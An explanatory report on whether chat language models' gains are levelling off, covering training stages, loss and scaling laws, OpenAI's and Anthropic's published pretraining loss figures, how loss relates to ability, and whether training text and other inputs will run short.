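# Capability limits of chat-based language models and whether their gains are levelling off

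## What chat models are and what a plateau would mean

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar products of this kind. Each uses at least one neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, or weights. The network takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

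Critics have argued since at least 2022 that this way of building AI is close to its limit, but the models have kept improving, though unevenly. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, reports that a Google system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test got the time right in 50.1% of cases. Whether such a record points to a plateau depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least five different claims. It helps to know how developers make these models in order to tell those claims apart.

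### From next-token prediction to agents

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers start with random parameters, feed the network a vast amount of text and code, and adjust the parameters so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. For the most advanced models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts for governments. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use because it treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Given a request for a soup recipe, it may well continue with more requests, as if the page were a list of them.

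All training after pretraining is called post-training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the stage that fits a base model to a purpose, such as following instructions. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. This stage uses far less text than pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an example of about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining, or one token for every 6,700. Fine-tuning teaches the model the form of an answer, but so little text can hardly be the source of most of its knowledge.

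The next stage is preference tuning. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their preferences. They then adjust the chat model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization, which takes less compute, trains the chat model on the comparisons without a reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, says this stage shapes taste well and correctness poorly. This is to be expected, since human readers, and models trained to predict their preferences, can favor a fluent answer that is wrong.

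Reasoning training replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, software tests the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives an example, adapted from real responses to a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then explained away the misfit. A reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. The example shows the extra work going into testing possible answers, though one riddle can't measure how much this helps. A longer chain of steps also uses more computing for every answer. This report calls that extra computing "answer-time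 computing", whether it is used for longer reasoning, repeated attempts or several copies of a model working together.

The order of the stages matters because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so the model must already succeed some of the time. *What Broke & Why* describes a model that was trained to run searches using reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. Its queries were malformed and every attempt failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat.

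Finally, developers put the model inside a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and content filters. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take many actions towards a goal. The harness is the software around the model that manages tools, memory and the number of attempts. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and harness together, and a better harness can raise the score even if the model is unchanged.

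Outsiders can rarely inspect all of this. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an exception, a family of models whose developers published the data and the intermediate models along with the finished ones. Their training also includes a "midtraining" stage that the simple scheme leaves out. It follows the main pretraining mix and uses high-quality data meant to start building reasoning ability early. The boundary between pretraining and what follows is therefore partly a matter of labelling, which complicates the discussion below.

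### Loss

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. They take a passage that the model did not train on, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms of those probabilities with the sign reversed:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower scores on this measure are better. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines the pretraining objective as the same sum of log-probabilities with the opposite sign, so a model that does better on the objective also does better on this measure.

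Suppose a passage has two tokens to predict, and the model gave the right one a probability of 0.8 the first time and 0.2 the second. The logarithms are −0.22 and −1.61, and the loss is 0.92. A model that gave the right token 0.4 both times would have the same loss, because 0.4 is the geometric mean of 0.8 and 0.2 (the square root of their product). Using the ordinary average, 0.5, would give a loss of 0.69, which is too low. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, since a right token that the model gave a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

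Loss can never reach zero on ordinary text, because nobody could be certain of a stranger's next word, so any loss curve must eventually flatten. Gains also shrink before that point. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and computing, include diminishing returns, so a flattening curve may be exactly what they predict. Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do for anyone. A fall from 0.92 to 0.82 means that the typical probability of the right token rose from 0.40 to 0.44, but it does not show whether the model has learned to do long division.

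### Five claims that share a word

In this report, a plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of improvement on a stated measure. In much of the public argument, people don't name the measure, so they can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether there is a plateau. The table lists the five claims most often called a plateau.

| Claim | Observation that would support it | Observation often mistaken for support |
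|---|---|---|
| Base models stop predicting text better | Over several larger pretraining runs, loss on fresh text stops falling, or falls by clearly less than the scaling law predicts | A disappointing product launch; a rising price for each further cut in loss |
| The inputs run out | Usable text, chips, power or research ideas stop growing, and developers find no substitute | Poor financial returns; a developer's choice to release a smaller model |
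| Test scores stop rising because the test is full | The best scores crowd near the maximum, while a harder test still separates the same models | A flat line of scores well below the maximum, where the test still has room |
| Some tasks stay impossible at any size | A proof that covers the system as people use it, or a failure rate that holds steady as size, training and answer-time computing all grow | One model's failure on one puzzle |
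| Gains do not become reliable work | Success on real tasks of a given kind stays flat while test scores climb | Progress that is slower than a forecast; weak productivity figures |

Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

Claims about base models are the hardest for outsiders to check. Stanford HAI reports that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Even when anyone can download a model, its base version can be unavailable, as with Qwen 3 32B, the Chinese model that Olmo's developers compare with their own. So commentators tend to judge base models by finished products. But a product reflects every stage of development and a decision about price and speed, and any of these could explain an unimpressive launch.

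The *International AI Safety Report* considers it plausible that bottlenecks in data or energy will cause a slowdown or plateau before 2030, but it also considers continued progress at the present rate and a sharp acceleration plausible. A shortage would limit ability only indirectly, because better methods can stretch a fixed supply. Olmo's developers say that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to its Qwen counterpart after training on a sixth as many tokens. They ran the comparison themselves on tests they selected, and the models are well short of the frontier, but the result is enough to show that the number of training tokens does not alone determine what a model will be able to do.

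When scores bunch at the top of a test, people can mistake this for a stall in ability. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the same survey's chapter on test results, reports that evaluations are falling behind the progress they were meant to measure. It also finds that the gap between the leading models is shrinking, which may only mean that the followers are catching up, not that models are reaching a ceiling. One cheap way to catch up is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions successful cases with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can close the gap without any improvement in the strongest models.

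The clock-reading result shows that the best model tested was unreliable at something a child can do, and anyone who plans to rely on these systems should take it seriously. But people stretch the result too far when they treat it as proof that models can never learn the task. On OSWorld, a set of tasks that agents carry out on real computer operating systems, Stanford HAI records a rise in success from 12% to about 66%, so anyone who had read the 12% as a permanent limit would have been wrong. Agents still failed about one attempt in three, however, and a steep rise on one set of tasks does not guarantee a rise on another.

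That remaining third leads to the claim about work. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the tendency of systems to do better in tests than in practice. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post on his own newsletter. He argues that tests favour tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping with much shorter stretches of real work than the best-known forecasts imply. The selection effect he describes is real and hard to avoid. By his account, the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete at 80% success inside the company grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than forecast. That is evidence against the forecasts, but it would be a plateau only if growth had also slowed compared with its own earlier rate, and a few months at one company are weak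 evidence for that.

### What "the current approach" covers

The claim that "the current approach" has hit its limit is also ambiguous. The phrase can mean pretraining alone, with more text, more computing and a bigger base model. It can also mean the whole recipe, including reasoning training, answer-time computing, tools and harness, so a claim about limits may be true of pretraining but false of the whole recipe.

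Two publications with roots at Stanford show how easily claims about a plateau can be misread. In April 2026 the AI Index opened its list of findings with "AI capability is not plateauing." In November the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which convenes a panel of experts every five years, published its own list. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the first finding is that scaling is running into constraints of data and computing. The technology news site The Next Web covered the study in *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), under a headline that described scaling as "running out of road". The first headline is about capability and the second is about scaling, but a reader might take them as a change in Stanford's position.

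These documents give no sign that it had. The AI Index began as an offshoot of AI100, and the researcher Toby Walsh sits on both the Index's steering committee and the AI100 panel. The Index based its finding on test scores and on how many people use the systems, whereas the panel was writing about inputs and the practice of adding ever more data and computing. In the same sentence, the panel says that the frontier is shifting towards reasoning and answer-time computing. According to Constantin, the panel thinks that what comes next will depend on better algorithms, more modestly sized models and letting them reason for longer. In the last item on its list, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented. It also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", which concerns economic returns and is compatible with any view of what the models can do.

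The wider meaning has probably become the more useful one. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Developers kept training larger models in that period, so the finding does not show that pretraining had stopped producing gains. But it does mean that evidence about pretraining alone now covers less of what makes a new model better than the last.

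The two meanings are still linked, though. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", meaning that it brings out what earlier training put into the model and adds little of its own. If that is right, a stall in pretraining would eventually stall the rest of the recipe too, once developers had brought out most of what their base models contain. If reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do things it couldn't do before, the recipe could keep improving long after the base model stops. Whether a pretraining limit implies a general one depends mainly on which of these is true, and that has to be settled by experiment.

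It also matters which input runs short. A lack of new text would mostly affect pretraining, because reasoning training uses problems with checkable answers and answer-time computing needs no new text. A shortage of chips or power would affect the other methods too, because reasoning training, long answers and agents that work for hours all run on the same kind of hardware as pretraining. A developer who moves from bigger models to longer thinking still needs chips and power.

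## Training runs: whether newer models still predict text better

The leading AI companies kept their training losses secret until November 2026, when OpenAI published its figures going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own about two weeks later. Loss is still falling at both companies, and at OpenAI it fell much faster in 2026 than before. But OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for a long stretch between 2023 and 2025, when talk of a "wall" became common. Whether that stretch was a limit depends partly on how much improvement people should have expected from a bigger training run.

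### How much a bigger run should help

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. In 2022 they trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the same team built to test it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the floor, the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. The N term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the D term is the extra loss from limited data.

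Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or about 1.937. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a developer with ten times the computing could use about 3.16 times as many of each. The loss would then be 1.69 + 0.0564 + 0.1182, or about 1.865, a drop of 0.072, or just under 4%. The typical probability of the right token would rise from 14.4% to 15.5%.

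Another tenfold increase would cut the loss by 0.051, and the one after that by 0.036. The formula predicts these diminishing returns, so a developer who spends ten times as much and gets a 4% improvement has got the expected result, even if it seems disappointing for the money. A loss clearly above 1.865 would have meant that the law had failed. In 2024 almost nobody outside the companies could tell whether the law had held.

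The formula also shows why increasing model size alone is a poor strategy. A model with infinitely many parameters, trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, would lower the loss by at most 0.083, hardly more than the balanced tenfold run would. Developers also need more text, and its supply is a separate problem.

These constants hold only for one way of building and training a model, on one body of text split into tokens in one way. Cleaner data or a better network design can lower the loss for the same amount of computation, so a curve that follows the formula for a while can later drop below it.

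### The wall reported in 2024

In late 2024, several news reports suggested that larger training runs had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. The newsletter Understanding AI collected them that December in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. The Information had reported that Orion, which OpenAI intended as the successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg had reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest planned model, had slipped. Anthropic had promised to release Opus that year, then removed the date from its website.

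SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, gave a different explanation for why Claude 3.5 Opus had not been released. It reported that Anthropic had finished training the model, that the model had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. This is plausible given Anthropic's prices, which were $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company that could move most of a large model's ability into a much less expensive one had little reason to sell the large one. Outsiders could not check either SemiAnalysis's account or Bloomberg's.

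OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 followed six months later, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that it was trained with less computing power than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 therefore can't show that scaling has failed, since OpenAI had not scaled up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, a post on the Alignment Forum, took the decision not to scale up as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from more pretraining at that point, and judged that pretraining was giving weaker returns than it once had. But a company could also choose more reasoning training over a larger base model because it gave more improvement for the money that year, and that choice would be very weak evidence that pretraining had reached a limit.

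### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November 2026, in an essay arguing for common limits on development based partly on loss. He uses the term "log-perplexity", another name for the loss defined earlier. The figures cover 13 models, all measured on the same text. Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, describes that text as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI kept out of training.

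Pachocki gives the values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in his text. The Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin (机器之心), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports several of the others to three decimal places, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes where some of the rest lie on the graph. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave to the right token.

| Model | Loss of its base model | Typical probability of the right token |
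|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | close to GPT-4.5 | about 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | roughly 0.82 | about 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but its base model predicted OpenAI's code only about as well as GPT-4's. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. So the people who said in those years that OpenAI's base models had stalled were largely right about the models on sale.

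The flat stretch in loss is weak evidence of a limit, because it doesn't include several larger runs that failed to lower the loss. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, which suggests that OpenAI took one base model, or close relatives of it, and trained it further in different ways. GPT-4.5, the run known to be large, did lower the loss. Its improvement on GPT-4 was 0.034, less than half of the 0.08 that separated GPT-4 from GPT-3.5, so the reports of a smaller jump were accurate. The improvement is about 4% of GPT-4's loss, the same proportion that the Chinchilla formula gives for a tenfold increase in computing. This may be a coincidence, because the formula describes other text with a different minimum loss, and OpenAI has not said how much computing went into either model.

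In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. They plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which the fit placed in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. The factor of seven is uncertain, and Jiqizhixin gives METR's range as about 4 to 10.

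Two straight lines are a crude summary of these points. The earlier line slopes mainly because loss fell so much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and there was almost no lasting fall between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The later line is based on a handful of models released within a single year. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, nearly twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

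OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to AI doing some of the work, though Pachocki adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Meanwhile, its researchers kept finding improvements, and when the company solved its scaling problems around March 2026, it could apply all these improvements at once, with far more computing than its last successful run had used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that month's model, known internally as Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates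 put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for at least one further step up in scale.

This explanation fits the table well. If GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-4.5, then the first part of the 2026 fall only returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier, and the new progress came between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2. If the explanation is right, OpenAI will slow down once it has used its backlog, which future results can test. At the fast rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, while at the old rate it would need almost a year and a half. Until OpenAI publishes more points, it would be unwise to extend the steep line far into 2027. But catching up is still progress, and a base model at its limit would not produce it.

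### Objections to the figures

The most serious weakness of the series is that the test text consists entirely of OpenAI's own code. Training on more code would lower this loss even if the models learned nothing more about history or medicine. Pachocki says he chose the set because his company relies on it most, and he concedes that code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. A later model could also benefit from training on newer code that resembles the test code.

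The test set is also small, which OpenAI admits, according to Mowshowitz. He reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, a frequent critic of claims about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it is possible. A small set adds noise, so the 0.002 difference between o1 and o3 means little. Noise matters less for the large differences, because every model is tested on the same passages and an unusually hard one is hard for all of them. Only a flaw that favours the newest models could create a fall from about 0.91 to 0.76, and the most likely ones are the mix of training data and leakage from the test text.

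Another complaint is that the graph may not correct for a change in the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI moved to one of about 200,000 with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.91 on them, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have a loss of 910/950, or 0.958. That increase of 0.048 is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

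A larger vocabulary makes newer models look worse, so the switch may have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it did, the flat stretch was less flat than it seems, and METR's factor of seven is too high. But the switch happened in 2024, so it cannot explain a fall in 2026.

One can compare models with different tokenizers by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, since the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Taylor and McCoy propose another correction in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. Either method would make OpenAI's series more convincing.

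The last objection, that the curve comes from only one company, has lost some force. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced a loss of 0.819 and placed it in the same range as that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A single result cannot show a trend, but this one eases the worry about leakage, since Microsoft's model presumably did not train on OpenAI's private code and still did about as well as an OpenAI model from the same year.

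Anthropic's figures are more informative. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's figures for its models' losses since the first Claude. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Anthropic's numbers look much lower than OpenAI's, but that doesn't show that its models are better.

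According to Jiqizhixin, the loss of Anthropic's models was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus a year later. It then fell to 0.279 and stayed there for three versions of Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025. The loss was 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.243 for Opus 5.5 in September. Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale, has a loss of 0.237, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.225.

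On this curve, loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. That is about twice as fast, which is milder than the sharp downward turn in 2026 that Jiqizhixin describes and well short of OpenAI's factor of seven. Even the doubling depends on the unreleased model. Companies have a new model in-house for some time before they sell it, so a curve that dates its early points by release and its last point by completion will bend downwards even if progress is steady. Among the models Anthropic has released, the rate in 2026 is close to what it was before.

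Anthropic's series supports the claim that base models are still improving, but it is only weak evidence that the whole industry has sped up. It also supports the view that OpenAI's jump was at least partly a recovery from its own lull.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations each to train, and many took far less, Jiqizhixin reports. Kaplan's explanation is that better methods have come to matter more than the size of the run. If so, these losses fell mainly because Anthropic changed the recipe, and less because it moved further along a fixed curve. The Chinchilla formula would then limit progress less than some feared, but progress would be harder to forecast, because researchers can calculate what ten times the computing will do under a given recipe but not when they will find a better one. The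 total for a single run also leaves out the computing that Anthropic used for experiments and for generating training data, so it is a poor measure of the total computing behind the improvement.

### Whether lower loss means more ability

Pachocki believes that better prediction makes models more capable, and that loss is the best single guide to what a model can learn to do. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results.

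This history starts from known abilities and matches them to losses in hindsight. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematics but points out that correlations are easy to find here, because almost everything about these models has improved over time. Training methods changed along with the base model, and either could have caused the gains.

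Anthropic's comparison of loss with test results is a better check. It uses the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Jiqizhixin gives these pairs:

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
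| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in their public one, so comparing scores between the two companies would be unfair. Within each company, a lower loss clearly does not guarantee a higher score. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points but have practically the same loss, and GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. This is because companies measure this loss before reasoning training begins, so it does not reflect any gains from that training.

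Across larger gaps between models, lower loss goes with higher scores. At both companies, the models with the lowest losses in the table have the highest scores. But between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the score rose by almost five points while loss fell by 0.002. The step to Fable 5.2 brought about the same gain, with a loss reduction more than five times as large. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it is a poor measure of the finished product.

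The timing of progress also suggests that a given fall in loss does not bring a fixed gain in ability. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the index by company and found the 2024 acceleration only at OpenAI, whose base models had stalled. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell several times faster than before, but METR found no acceleration of similar size in the ability index, as Jiqizhixin reports.

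The connection between loss and accuracy can be even weaker on single tasks. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two families of open models, OPT and Pythia, at sizes from 70 million to 30 billion parameters. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, loss fell by 31% from the smallest OPT model to the largest, but accuracy stayed at 19% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On arithmetic, loss fell by a similar amount and accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. On identifying paraphrased questions, accuracy was about 60% at every size.

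This is weak evidence about today's chat models. Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on models that were already old, and says the results may not carry over to systems such as GPT-4 and Claude. The experiments measured loss on the test answers, not on ordinary text. Each test used 250 questions, too few to distinguish 19% from 20% and only just enough to distinguish either from guessing. In a separate experiment in the same paper, two of these models scored 50% and 44% on questions from the same exam, which would fit a sample of only 16 questions. OpenAI had already reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86% on the full exam. The flat line therefore applies only to small models of one generation, though it still shows that loss on a task can fall a long way before accuracy changes.

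There is a simple reason why this happens. Suppose a task needs 20 tokens in a row to be right, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability p^20:

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

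In the right-hand column alone, the model appears to do nothing for a long time and then suddenly learn. Researchers dispute whether such jumps, known as emergent abilities, are real or a product of how the models are scored. Wei and colleagues documented in 2022 that certain abilities seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a measure which gives partial credit shows steady improvement. Marín adds that some abilities may never emerge in a given kind of model, though the evidence for that is thin, as we have seen.

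The dispute matters less in practice than its intensity suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good argument that a sudden jump in scores need not involve anything mysterious inside the model. But a program with one wrong line may not run, so a person who needs it to run is right to use the all-or-nothing score. For that person the jump is real, and they could not have predicted its timing from a forecast of smoothly falling loss.

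*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that choosing the model with the lower loss will not always pick the more accurate one, because a more confident model must also be right sufficiently more often to have the lower loss. For example, on ten yes-or-no questions, a cautious model might give the right answer a probability of 0.55 on seven and 0.45 on the other three, so it would get 70% right with a loss of 0.66. A confident model might give the right answer a probability of 0.98 on eight and 0.02 on two. It would get 80% right, but its two confident mistakes would raise its loss to 0.80.

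A future flattening of the curve would therefore be hard to interpret. OpenAI does not know the floor for its own code, the value E below which no model's loss could fall. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, loss will fall more slowly while each small reduction brings a larger gain in ability. The table of 20-token tasks shows how this could happen. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the loss by 0.118 and adds 11 percentage points of success, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.041 but adds 46 points. From outside, a curve that flattened because models were nearing the floor would look much the same as one that flattened because the method had stopped working. Telling them apart would require testing what the models can do.

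## Whether text, chips, power and research ideas will run short

A loss curve can also flatten because developers run out of training inputs. Public text has the clearest end date, around 2028 by the best-known estimate, but developers have several ways to stretch the supply. Power is the input most likely to limit the largest training runs before 2030. Research ideas are the hardest input to judge, because estimates of how quickly they arrive differ by a factor of more than ten, and AI now does some of the research.

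### How much text people have written

Nobody can count all the text on the web, so Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated it from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. They took the average length of a page, about 7,000 bytes of plain text, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. At about four bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. Their central estimate, in a 2024 revision, is 510 trillion, because they used a range for each figure instead of a single value. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

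Villalobos and colleagues adjusted the raw total of 510 trillion tokens for quality and repetition. Much of the web is too poor to help a model, and they judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance. But developers can train on good text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repetition could make a dataset worth between 3 and 15 times its size, with each extra pass adding less. Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at 5, because reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make. The two adjustments nearly cancel out. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens, counted four times, is about 400 trillion, the effective stock in their forecast.

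The largest known training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens becomes 400 trillion in a little over four years, which gives the central date of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date comes about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on more than the Chinchilla recipe's 20 tokens per parameter, as many do to make answers cheaper.

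This forecast depends on demand as much as supply, and demand may have grown more slowly than assumed. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla recipe, or about 41 trillion with five times as many tokens per parameter. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer operations than that. Unless the company uses far more text per parameter, it has therefore needed only a small part of the stock of text, and 2026 looks too early a date for it to run out.

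Other sources of human text would help less than their size suggests. Social media and messaging apps hold perhaps two quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues conclude that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write new text is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

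### Text written by models

Models can generate almost unlimited text. OpenAI's were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. But it is unclear whether new models can learn much from this text. In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and found that the output became more uniform and less realistic with each generation, an effect they called model collapse.

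For example, suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text. Even if a model learns this frequency perfectly, a 1,000-word sample of its output will miss the word 37% of the time. A second model trained only on a sample that misses the word cannot learn it, and neither can any model after it. Rare facts and unusual styles disappear in the same way.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this set-up throws away the human text at every step, which real developers have no reason to do. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. They also showed that in a simple linear model, the error grows by the same amount every generation if new data replace the old. If the data accumulate, generation n adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds 1.65 times its starting value.

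The reply removes most of the worry that AI-written pages will ruin future models, as long as developers keep their older text. But a model that avoids collapse may still learn little from the added text. Villalobos and colleagues cite work in which repeated training on synthetic data gave diminishing or even negative returns. Synthetic data works best in subjects where outputs can be checked automatically, such as mathematics, programming and games.

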